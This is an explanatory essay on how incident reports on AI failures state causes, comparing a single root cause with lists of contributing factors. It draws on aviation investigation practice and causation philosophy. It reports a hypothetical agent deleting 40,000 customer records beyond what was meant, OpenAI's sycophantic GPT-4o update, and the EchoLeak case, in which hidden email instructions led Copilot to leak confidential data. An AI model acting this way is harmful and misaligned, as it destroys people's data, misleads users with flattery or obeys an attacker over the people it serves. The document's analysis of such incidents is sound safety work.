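# How incident reports on AI failures state causes: one root cause or a list of contributing factors

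## What an incident report is and what counts as a cause

A post-incident report is a written account of what happened when a system failed, why, and what will change as a result. Software engineers call it a postmortem. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, or acted outside its permitted bounds in a way that could have caused harm. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) write these reports about their own systems, and outside investigators sometimes do too. Nearly all the reports state causes, but accident investigators have never agreed on a single meaning of "cause".

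Definitions of "incident" also differ, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found when they compared those in use in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union, in its AI Act, count only events in which harm occurred. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accept near misses. Aviation has long covered both kinds of event. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, notes in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) that an accident and a "serious incident" differ only in the result.

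### What a report contains and what it is for

A typical postmortem has a timeline, a statement of the impact, an account of the causes and a list of actions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) recommends a similar order for air accident reports: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The conclusions should list the immediate causes and the deeper systemic ones together.

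Incident report forms for AI systems are newer and less consistent, Sidhu and colleagues found. All the frameworks they compared cover the timeline, the systems involved, the causes and the impact, but they differ considerably in how they handle causes. The European Commission first asks only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. The OECD wants reporters to distinguish a direct cause from a contributing factor at the outset, and to pick from categories such as human error and intentional misuse. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of incident reports among the field's unsolved problems.

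A retailer uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate software tools, to look after its customer database. One evening an employee tells the agent to clear out the old accounts. She means a few hundred accounts left over from testing. The agent deletes the records of 40,000 customers who joined more than a year ago. Four conditions lie behind the loss:

- The agent's credential, the digital key that tells the database what its holder may do, was too broad. It allowed the agent to delete any record, although the job called for access to the test accounts alone.
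- The instruction was ambiguous.
- No confirmation step existed, so nobody had to approve a large deletion.
- The newest backup was three weeks old. Engineers could bring the records back only as they had stood then, and three weeks of orders, refunds and changes of address were gone for good.

The engineers who have to get the agent running again want a condition they can change this week to prevent a repeat, such as "there was no confirmation step". Other companies that run agents have little use for the details of one retailer's approval screen, so they need a statement general enough to apply to their own systems, such as "the agent held standing permission to do far more than its tasks required".

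To hold people accountable, a report needs to identify the relevant decisions and who made them, including who issued the credential, who knew how broad it was, and who had the authority to narrow it. A customer seeking compensation for a vanished refund claim wants to connect her loss to someone who owes her money. For her, the backup may be the most important fact in the file, because a recent one would have prevented her loss. An engineer asking why the deletion happened could leave the backup out.

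*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent worked from) and cognitive errors (failures in how the agent understood or decided). It lists unclear instructions and excessive tool access as contextual factors. The paper uses several categories because each kind of cause needs a different correction from a different party. In the retailer's case, the model's developer could train the agent to ask when an instruction has two readings, and the retailer could limit what the credential gives access to.

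Some laws and rules try to keep the purposes of an investigation separate. ICAO makes prevention the sole objective of an air accident investigation, excludes apportioning blame or liability, and advises States to consider a separate inquiry for other purposes. Lawmakers recognise that this separation is incomplete. Ireland's *Merchant Shipping (Investigation of Marine Accidents) Act 2025* bars investigators from setting out to attribute fault but requires them to report fully on the causes, even where a reader could infer fault from the findings. People who have suffered a loss may want something different from an investigation. The Human Diver's *What is the purpose of an investigation*, an article on diving safety, relays a list from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker that includes the question of why the suffering occurred at all.

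### Trigger, root cause, probable cause, contributing factor

Four terms recur in these reports. The trigger is the last event before the failure, which sets it off but may not explain it. In the retailer's case, the trigger is the agent's delete command. The root cause is the condition that investigators treat as the origin of the failure and whose removal, they say, will prevent a repeat. The retailer could choose the broad credential or, about as easily, the missing confirmation step, because nothing in the events marks either one as the root. "Probable cause" is the legal term for the formal causal finding that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must issue. A contributing factor is a condition whose absence would have made the incident less likely or less severe, and all four of the retailer's conditions qualify.

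That last definition follows ICAO, which defines both "causes" and "contributing factors" as acts, omissions, events or conditions, alone or in combination. Causes are those that led to the accident or incident, while contributing factors are those without which it would have been less likely or its consequences less severe. ICAO adds that identifying either does not assign fault or determine anyone's liability.

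The first definition gives no test for what "led to" means, so an investigator has to decide. The old backup is a doubtful case under that definition because it didn't lead to any deletion, but it passes the test in the second definition. ICAO's usage has changed. ICAO's *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008), a working paper by its Secretariat, quotes a manual of the time that defines a cause as anything whose elimination would have prevented the occurrence or reduced the injuries or damage. The backup would count outright as a cause under that older definition.

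The Secretariat wrote the paper to consider replacing "cause" with "contributing factors", which would bring final reports into line with the ideas of safety management. The States that commented were divided. One objected that "cause", unlike "contributing factors", excludes other explanations. Others answered that their legislation required them to establish a cause. ICAO kept both terms. It added its definition of contributing factors in 2013, and Annex 13 now lets States use either term or both. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations wants the word "causes" removed. Its *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose investigators don't use the word.

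### The counterfactual test

ICAO's second definition uses the counterfactual test. An investigator imagines that one condition had been absent, holds everything else fixed, and works out whether the incident would still have happened.

If the agent's credential had been limited to the test accounts, the database would have refused the command and the 40,000 records would have survived. This is close to certain, because databases enforce permissions mechanically. The effect of a clearer instruction is less certain. If the employee had written "delete the accounts labelled as tests", the agent would very probably have deleted only those. But a language model's output usually depends partly on chance, so it can get a clear instruction wrong or a vague one right. The effect of a confirmation step depends on the employee. If she expected a few hundred deletions and saw a request for 40,000, she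 would likely have refused it, unless months of harmless requests had taught her to click "yes" without reading. ICAO's phrasing in terms of probability therefore fits the instruction and the confirmation step better than a flat yes or no.

The old backup affected only how severe the incident was, while the credential, the instruction and the missing confirmation step affected whether it occurred at all. If the retailer had made a fresh backup that morning, the agent would still have deleted the same records, but the retailer would have permanently lost less than a day of data instead of three weeks.

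Three conditions pass the test for occurrence, and the test does not rank them, which is already a problem for an investigator who wants a single answer. Conditions that nobody would put in a report also pass. The retailer's decision to buy an agent is one example, because the records would be safe if it had never bought one.

A worse problem arises when the same harm could have happened in either of two ways. Suppose the retailer had also left a shared maintenance account within the agent's reach, with the same power to delete, and the agent would have used it if the database had refused its own credential. Narrowing only the agent's credential would not have saved the records, because the agent would have deleted them through the maintenance account, and closing only that account would have left the agent free to delete them with its own credential, as it did. An investigator who tests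 each condition separately would have to rule out both as causes, although changing both together would have saved every record.

To fix this, investigators can also test conditions in combination, but that is practical only for a short list. Four conditions give fifteen combinations (2⁴ − 1), while twenty give more than a million, and investigators must judge what would have happened in each. In practice they have to choose which to test, and they can easily miss a second route that the agent never used, because it left no mark in the logs.

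### Mackie's answer

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) examines this problem using the example of a house fire that experts conclude was caused by a short-circuit. On his account, they mean that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that were together enough to cause the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. He points out that they cannot mean the short-circuit was sufficient by itself, because there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. They also cannot mean that it was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have burned the same house.

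He called such a thing an "inus condition", from the initials of an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. "Necessary" can mislead slightly, because a substitute might have filled the same place in the set. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, uses "non-redundant" instead, which is easier to grasp because it means that the rest of the set would not have been sufficient without that part.

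A result P occurs if and only if (AX or Y), where A is the candidate cause, X is whatever else A needed to produce P, and Y is all the other ways P could come about. For the retailer, A might be the broad credential and X the ambiguous instruction together with the missing confirmation step. Y would include an intruder or a failed disk. Someone who says that A caused P is usually claiming that A fits this formula, that A and X were both present, and that no set of conditions under Y was completely in place at the time.

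Mackie's theory handles the case of the spare maintenance account better than the plain test does. The set of conditions involving the maintenance account was incomplete because it required a refusal by the database, which never happened. The set involving the credential was complete, so the credential counts as a cause of the deletion even though the records would have been deleted anyway. Mackie reasons the same way about a crime for which the head of the gang would have sent other men if the first two had stayed at home.

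Mackie has no such answer when two sufficient sets are complete at the same time. If a faulty clean-up program had deleted the same records at the same instant as the agent, the case would match his barn example, where lightning and a tramp's cigarette reach the same straw together. Only the two candidates together meet his conditions. Mackie observes that people hesitate over the word "cause" in such cases anyway, and he leaves open whether to call each candidate a cause. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a summary of part of his later book, says that he made the simple counterfactual idea central to causation there, but immediately had to concede that cases with more than one sufficient cause are a problem for it.

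The maintenance account did not cause the deletion under Mackie's definition, and it is not a contributing factor under ICAO's, since its absence would have changed nothing. The retailer still has to close it. If the retailer narrows the credential but leaves the maintenance account open, the next ambiguous instruction can lead to another deletion. A list of causes can therefore be correct under any of these definitions and still omit something that needs fixing to prevent the next incident.

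Mackie also points out that the set of conditions depends on how one describes the result. If the result is "the agent deleted 40,000 records", the old backup is not in the set. If it is "customers permanently lost three weeks of data", the backup belongs in the set as much as the credential does. So whether the backup contributed to the occurrence or only to its severity depends partly on which outcome the investigator chose to explain.

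Mackie also argues that asking for the cause of something is incomplete until one says what the case is being compared with. He calls the range of comparison the causal field. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but not why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. If the retailer's engineers compare that evening with a hundred uneventful ones, the ambiguous instruction explains the difference, because the credential and the missing confirmation step were the same on every evening. If they compare their company with others whose staff give the same agent equally vague instructions, the credential explains the difference and the instruction does not. Mackie thought it largely arbitrary whether a given feature counts as a candidate cause or as part of the background. The purpose of a report removes some of the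 arbitrariness, since an engineer, a regulator and a claimant each have a comparison in mind. But their comparisons are not all the same, and Mackie's analysis does not imply that a result has only one cause.

Investigators disagree about how a report should state causes. Some hold that it should end by naming a single cause, which they call the root cause or the probable cause. Others hold that it should list every contributing factor without calling any of them the cause. A third group rejects both forms and holds that investigators should describe the safety control structure, meaning the people, rules and technical checks meant to keep a system within safe limits, and explain why the structure failed to keep the system within them.

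## The case for naming one cause

The retailer's engineers have a week before the agent goes back into service, and they can't tell from a list of four conditions which to change first. Someone has to choose, and people who favour naming one cause think it should be the investigators, who know the evidence best. They also want the investigators to publish their choice so that others can dispute it.

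Naming one root cause also predicts that fixing it will prevent similar failures. If the retailer names the broad credential as the root cause and narrows it, and another mass deletion follows, the verdict was clearly wrong or incomplete. A list of twelve contributing factors is harder to refute, because investigators can attribute a repeat to any factor not yet fixed. This test works only when failures are fairly frequent. If the retailer would have expected one such deletion in ten years, a year without one is almost no evidence that the repair worked.

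Defenders of naming a single cause add that people remember it. An engineer at another company who reads about the deletion once may remember only one sentence, though this is a plausible guess, not a finding. A single cause also usually has someone responsible for fixing it. When the causes lie with the employee, the software team and the people who run the backups, each can wait for the others to act.

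### How the NTSB reaches a probable cause

Federal law requires the NTSB to establish the "cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. Although that wording is singular, the regulations, as summarised in the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*, refer to one or more probable causes. They also bar the agency from investigating in order to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame.

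The NTSB investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, according to its publication *The Investigative Process*. To supplement its staff, it makes outside companies and organisations "parties" to an investigation. The parties help collect facts but take no part in the causal analysis, which NTSB staff do themselves. According to a U.S. Coast Guard instruction, parties may still submit their own proposed findings and probable cause in writing, so a manufacturer can argue for a different cause.

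The staff's draft report includes a proposed probable cause. The director of the office concerned can approve the report under delegated authority, or the members of the five-seat Board can consider it at a public meeting, where they vote on the probable cause, any changes to the draft and the safety recommendations (NTSB, 2024). Contributing factors come after the probable cause in the same finding, so the members also decide which conditions to name as the probable cause and which to list as contributing factors.

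The NTSB uses its public meetings to deliberate. In January 2026, the Board met to settle the cause of a collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision over the Potomac*, its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), explained that members and staff were discussing the draft together for the first time. Once the Board has issued recommendations, its staff keep in touch with each recipient and track what it does. Because a named body has to reply, the NTSB can make someone answerable without assigning blame.

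### Five whys

Toyota's method, the five whys, needs no board and no vote. An investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why of the answer, and continues until the answer is something the company can change for good. Five is a rule of thumb. For the retailer, with some invented details, the questions might run like this:

1. Why did the customers' records disappear? The agent deleted them.
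2. Why was it able to? Its credential covered every record in the database.
3. Why did the credential cover so much? An engineer had copied it from an administrator's account.
4. Why did he copy it? The company had no narrower credential for agents.
5. Why did it have none? Nobody had the job of deciding what agents may do.

Fixing the cause named in the fifth answer protects against more failures than fixing the one named in the second. Narrowing this agent's credential protects the customer database from this agent. Putting someone in charge of agents' permissions also covers the agents that the retailer buys next year. But the second question had another true answer, that nobody had to approve a large deletion, and an investigator who gave that answer would have arrived at a different root cause.

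Jin, Bei and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures*, applied the method to software incidents at a bank. When a failure has no clear owner, they write, teams debate whose it is, someone restarts the service, and the same fault returns. Their remedy was a set of AI agents built on the language model GPT-4o. One agent identified the symptom, another repeatedly asked why and had to attach evidence to each answer, and a third compared the result with past incidents and classified it.

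This analysis traced more than 70% of the problems that staff had attributed to outside factors, such as management or vendors, to the bank's own code or to missing automation. In one case the team searched 5,535 software projects for a defect it had found and identified the same defect in 415 files. An advantage of naming a precise cause is that engineers can search for it in other systems, which they can't do with a cause like "poor communication between teams".

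Jin and colleagues also report 45% fewer major incidents over a year at a global finance company. They were evaluating their own tool and had no similar company without it for comparison, so other changes may explain some of the drop. They acknowledge that there is no record of the true root causes to check the agents' findings against. Later reviews agreed with the agents in 95% of cases, but reviewers can make the same mistakes as the agents. The agents also drew their evidence from software development records, where a coding fault is probably easier to find than a management one. In their comparison of methods, they describe the five whys as simple and scalable but prone to oversimplification and human bias.

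### Why people single out a cause

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) defends the habit of picking one cause, which some philosophers have regarded as a distraction. It quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that nobody has the right to call one of them alone the cause. It also quotes David Lewis, who called the practice "invidious discrimination" and said nothing more about it.

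Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the word "cause" is useful because it picks out the conditions worth changing. Someone who knows how every condition in a case depends on the others can already predict what would happen if any of them changed, so applying "cause" to all of them equally would add nothing. For example, a student who failed a test would not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher, but it is more useful for her to think about how much she drank the night before.

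On this account, people pick as the cause something abnormal, meaning something that is rare, breaks a rule or departs from the way a thing should work. In one experiment, participants read about a receptionist whose pens are for administrative assistants only. An assistant and a professor each take one, and none is left when she needs to write down an important message. Although the two actions contributed equally to the problem, participants gave an average of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 to the statement that the professor caused it, while other participants gave 2.8 to the same statement about the assistant.

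To test whether the participants were only blaming the professor, Hitchcock and Knobe ran a study with 3,422 people, 327 of whom said they were professional philosophers or had a doctorate in philosophy. In one story, a machine short-circuits because a correctly placed black wire and a misplaced red wire touch the battery at the same time. The red wire scored 4.9 as the cause and the black wire 2.7, even though people don't blame wires. In another story, a patient recovers after a doctor breaks hospital policy to approve a drug and a pharmacist approves it in the ordinary way. The doctor's decision scored clearly higher than the pharmacist's, 3.9 to 2.5, but 3.9 is just below the middle of the scale, so on average people did not quite agree that the doctor caused the recovery.

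Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit is sensible as well as common. Correcting what is abnormal tends to work in future cases, and it leaves the rest of the system as its designers expected it to be. The retailer could instead leave the credential unchanged and train every employee to write unambiguous instructions. That would compensate for one abnormality by adding another, and it would fail the first time someone wrote an ordinary, ambiguous instruction.

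What counts as abnormal depends on what it is compared with, as it did for Mackie. Germund Hesslow centred his account of causal selection on comparison, and the philosopher Rebecca Schweder argues that the choice of cause depends on a reference class, which reflects what the person asking and the person answering already believe.

The thing people call the cause is also sometimes no better a target for intervention than something they don't call a cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Everyone says that Suzy broke it, but *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose* points out that stopping Suzy would do no more to save the bottle than stopping Billy. The retailer's spare maintenance account is in Billy's position. Hitchcock and Knobe accept that ordinary judgement will sometimes miss the best intervention, and claim only that it tends towards good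 ones. Their experiments tested which condition people will call a cause, not whether investigators who name one cause prevent more accidents.

### Risk and the cost of repair

Some invented numbers separate a condition's causal role from its value as a target. Suppose the retailer gives the agent 200 clean-up jobs a year. On any one job there is a 0.1 chance that the credential is too broad, a 0.2 chance that the instruction is ambiguous and a 0.5 chance that nobody checks a large deletion. A disaster needs all three. If they are independent, the risk per job is

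0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or 1%, which means two disasters a year on average. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the product, to 0.5%. Eliminating any one brings it to zero. The arithmetic gives no condition more causal weight than the others.

Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, raises the same difficulty for the idea that people name the best place to intervene. If an outcome needs several conditions, removing any one of them prevents it equally well. He adds that how easy it is to intervene should matter too. People can do little about lightning, for example, even though it is rare.

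Suppose that each disaster costs the retailer $100,000. It can halve the credential problem by auditing permissions for $2,000, the unchecked deletions by building an approval screen for $8,000, or the ambiguous instructions by training its staff for $30,000. Any of these, done first, prevents one disaster a year. The credential comes first because it is the cheapest to fix. If the database vendor charged $50,000 for narrower permissions, the approval screen would come first, even though the incident was the same.

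The later repairs are worth less, because each one halves a smaller risk:

| Repair, in order | Risk per job afterwards | Expected loss prevented in the first year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit permissions | 0.5% | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Build an approval screen | 0.25% | $50,000 | $8,000 |
| Train staff | 0.125% | $25,000 | $30,000 |

The retailer should start with the credential and also build the screen. The first-year figures don't justify paying for the training. This supports the advocates of naming one cause on where to begin, but a retailer that fixed only that cause would miss out on the screen, which is worth six times its price.

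Even here, rarity is of some use in choosing which condition to fix. Taking five percentage points off the credential's 0.1 probability cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%, while taking five points off the 0.5 chance of an unchecked deletion cuts it only to 0.9%. If every percentage point cost the same to remove, the rarest condition would be the best target, which fits how Hitchcock and Knobe found that people choose causes. In practice, the costs are seldom equal. Hitchcock and Knobe say that their criteria have nothing to do with economic cost, and they contrast their view with that of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who treats whoever could have avoided a harm most cheaply as its cause.

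The calculation also assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the same hurried team sets up broad credentials and skips the checks, so that nobody checks deletions when the credential is broad, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Reducing the team's workload might then also help, although workload was not one of the three conditions.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

A 2025 incident at Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, suited a search for specific defects. Users complained through August that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three faults in the software and hardware that run the model, not in the trained model itself. Engineers could reverse a change and see what happened, which they can't easily do with something a model has learned.

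The longest-running fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because users sent to the wrong server tended to stay on it. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

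On 25 August a faulty configuration reached Anthropic's TPU servers, which use Google's specialised chips. Claude writes by choosing one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word, and the fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Engineers reversed the configuration change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

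The remaining fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A change to the way Claude selects tokens exposed an error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. It replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient. Anthropic did not report what share of requests the compiler or configuration faults affected.

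Finding the faults took weeks. Anthropic's standard tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

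Anthropic in effect had three incidents at once, so the case supports three separate findings of cause for the defects. Repairing the routing would not have removed the Thai characters, and correcting the configuration would not have repaired the compiler. Each fault was enough to spoil some answers by itself, whereas the retailer's conditions did harm only together. Anthropic's status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), referred to "root causes" and to a mitigation for each.

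The fairest reading seems to be that the three bugs behind Claude's performance issues had separate causes but lasted for one shared reason. Anthropic said it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and more sensitive tests might have caught every bug sooner. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside engineers pointed to the difficulty of running Claude on three kinds of hardware. That helps to explain the confusing symptoms, but the routing bug was not a hardware problem.

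### Whether a verdict ends the inquiry early

The history of the compiler fault is a reason for caution about naming one cause. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision and rewrote the code to correct it. They then removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause. The mismatch was a real cause, but they had wrongly treated it as the only one. The workaround had also been hiding the error in the shortcut, and removing it exposed that error.

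The recurrence test eventually worked here, because the engineers investigated again after new failures. But it relied on users getting bad answers, and where a failure can kill people, waiting for a repeat is not an acceptable way to find out that a diagnosis was incomplete.

Defenders of naming one main cause reply that a report can still list other factors. The NTSB lists contributing factors after the probable cause, as it did in its report on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and it can address recommendations to any of them. An engineer short of time can read the main cause first, while a regulator can read the whole list. In the retailer's case, the report would name the credential as the main cause, then list the missing approval screen, the ambiguous instruction and the old backup, with an owner for each.

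The Board's finding on the January 2025 collision between a jet and an Army helicopter, which killed 67 people, shows how much a single statement of probable cause can include. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that the probable cause included the placement of a helicopter route near a runway, the aviation regulator's failure to evaluate the risk, overloaded controllers who lost track of the situation, and the Army's failure to tell pilots about errors in their altitude instruments. The Board listed contributing factors after the probable cause.

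A finding of this kind answers the charge that investigators stopped early, but it loses much of a verdict's appeal. Few readers will remember all of it, and it leaves several organisations to work out which repair comes first. It therefore works best when investigators keep the heading short and explain why they chose it. If the retailer put the credential first because it was the cheapest repair, the retailer should give that reason in its report, so that a company with different costs knows to choose again.

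## The case for listing every contributing factor

The Board's finding on the Potomac collision was already close to a list. People who favour lists would drop the heading "probable cause" and keep everything under it. They think investigators can use evidence to establish which conditions were necessary for an accident, but not which of them was the root cause.

### Conditions that do harm only together

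Richard Cook, a doctor, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise from the late 1990s, that accidents in systems such as hospitals, transport and power generation have several causes. These systems have many layers of protection, including backup equipment, training and work rules, which stop most errors before they do harm. An accident therefore needs several small failures at the same time, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. He thinks people do it because they need something specific to blame.

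In a 2009 post on the blog Kitchen Soap, *How Complex Systems Fail*, web operations engineer John Allspaw called the treatise required reading for his industry. In a later post on the same blog, he explained that engineers still like a single root cause because they would know which bug to fix and could give managers the quick answer they want. He compared looking for the root cause of a failure to looking for the root cause of a success.

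The retailer's deletion fits Cook's description, but Anthropic's three bugs fit it less well because each did harm by itself. Cook's argument also allows investigators to say openly which condition is most worth changing, even if none is the root cause. Hitchcock and Knobe think that is what people mean by "cause".

A better reason for a list is that the next accident will probably be different. Cook writes that complex systems always contain many flaws and that the mixture keeps changing, so an exact repeat is very unlikely. Suppose that a system has ten flaws and that any three of them together cause an accident. The number of dangerous combinations is

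(10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120.

Suppose a system has ten flaws and any three of them together can cause an accident, which makes 120 possible combinations. After an accident, investigators find the three flaws behind it. Repairing one of them removes 30% of the combinations, and repairing all three removes 71%. This example is invented, and real combinations are not equally likely. Any one of the three repairs would have prevented the accident that happened, so the other two help only by preventing accidents that haven't happened yet.

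Investigators use the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model to picture how flaws combine. Michael Walker and Kym Bills describe it in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) account of its methods. Each layer of protection is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes open when a pilot or an engineer makes an error. Others come from management decisions about staffing, training or design, and can go unnoticed for years. The model is useful mainly because it prompts an investigator who has found an error to ask what made it likely, which defence should have caught it, and why that defence was weak.

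In cybersecurity, investigators still tend to look for the one thing that went wrong. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends identifying contributing factors instead, on the grounds that engineers in aviation and similar fields have already removed the single points of failure, so the accidents that remain must have several causes. That premise holds better for airliners than for many computer networks, where one stolen password can be enough for a breach. According to the chapter *What investigative techniques should be used?*, some of the people consulted for the report wanted investigators to consider safeguards that a company could have had but didn't, while others feared that this would encourage speculation.

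### How investigators decide what to list

Australian air accident investigators once named a single cause in each report. In 1983 a tribunal criticised them for naming only a pilot's action, and they began to list "significant factors". But they usually included a factor only when they were certain or nearly certain of it. Investigators can be that sure about a broken part or a pilot's action but seldom about an organisation's role, so the lists still rarely included organisational factors.

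The ATSB responded by requiring less certainty. It defines a contributing factor as an event or condition that increased risk and without which, probably, the accident would not have happened, its consequences would have been less serious, or another contributing factor would not have existed. "Probably" means a likelihood of more than 66%, a threshold the ATSB took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

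Requiring a factor to increase risk excludes many of the odd conditions that pass the counterfactual test. In one of the ATSB's examples, a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, his train leaves late, and it collides with a bus at a level crossing. The collision wouldn't have happened if he had been on time, but running ten minutes late doesn't make a train more dangerous, so his lateness isn't listed. The retailer's decision to buy an agent would also be left out, unless the purchase was unusually risky.

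Investigators then ask whether each remaining condition existed and whether it influenced the accident or another contributing factor. If it existed but they can't show any influence, they ask whether it is important enough to report anyway. To test existence and influence, they fill in a table with every relevant item of evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it supports or opposes the finding. For the retailer's missing confirmation step, the table might include the employee's statement that she expected a few hundred deletions, which supports the finding, and a log from another program in which she approved most requests within a second, which opposes it.

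The test of importance covers the spare maintenance account, which did not influence the deletion but which the retailer still has to close. The ATSB would list it as an "other safety factor". The ATSB based its categories on those of the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which sorts its conclusions under three headings: findings as to causes and contributing factors, findings as to risk, and other findings. The maintenance account would go under findings as to risk. "Other findings" could include a statement that no intruder had entered the database, which would end a rumour. With these headings, a report can tell the retailer about a problem it has to fix without listing that problem as a cause.

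The ATSB also compares each condition with the next one in the chain, and not with the accident itself. This has a large effect on how far back investigators can go. Take the last answer in the retailer's five whys, that nobody had the job of deciding what agents may do, and suppose that investigators make these estimates:

- If somebody had had the job, the company would have created a narrow credential: 70%.
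- If a narrow credential had existed, the engineer would have used it: 70%.
- If he had used it, the database would have refused the deletion: 98%.

Every link is above 66%, so the ATSB would list the unfilled job as a contributing factor. If this is the only route from the unfilled job to the deletion, the probability that filling the job would have prevented the deletion is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.98 ≈ 0.48.

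Measured that way, the unfilled job fails the 66% test and would also fail a civil court's test of "more likely than not". Yet filling it would protect every agent the retailer buys. The ATSB defends its approach by arguing that the findings that would improve safety most are often the hardest to connect to a single accident. The drawback is that a report can list a factor that probably made no difference to the outcome, and few readers will realise it.

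Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, objected to the method after a fatal crash near Lockhart River in Queensland in 2005. Its chief executive denied that weaknesses in its oversight were directly linked to the pilots' errors, and the regulator told the inquest that 66% was too low. AeroSafety World (2008) reports that a government reviewer and the state coroner both found most of the criticism unwarranted. The coroner did doubt that anyone can measure the causes of human behaviour so precisely, and he was right. Under the ATSB's own guidelines, investigators should treat the boundaries as fuzzy. The number is still useful, because people differ widely in what they take "probably" to mean.

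### Causes and records for AI agents

Investigators can't fill in an evidence table if nobody kept the evidence. For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues therefore match their three categories of cause with the records that would help to identify each one:

| Category | Kinds of cause | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback; training methods; the developer's standing instructions; the code that connects the model to its tools | Design documents; logs of changes between versions; logs from the connecting code |
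| Contextual factors | The task as the user set it; the tools; the information available | The user's prompts; web pages and other outside text; each tool's version, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's chain of thought, responses and actions |

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it acts. This text, along with the model's responses and actions, can help with all three categories, but it may not reflect everything that drives the model. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws that an investigator can observe in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

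System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the most immediate cause of the harm. An investigator who stops at "the agent misunderstood the instruction" therefore leaves out the factors that led to the error, as one who stops at "pilot error" does.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could fill every category from public information. The software around the model failed to detect the instructions (a system factor), an attacker could place them in an inbox that the assistant read (a contextual factor), and the model complied (a cognitive error). But they couldn't tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised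 them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those errors may need different fixes, and investigators would need the logs and the chain of thought to tell them apart.

Developers often delete such records on a schedule, and under agreements with some customers, they store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation begins. If the records are gone, investigators can follow the ATSB's rule and write that the evidence was insufficient, rather than writing "unlikely" when they don't know.

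### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company described several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, but named no root cause. In a passage that Ezell and colleagues quote, OpenAI wrote that the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined.

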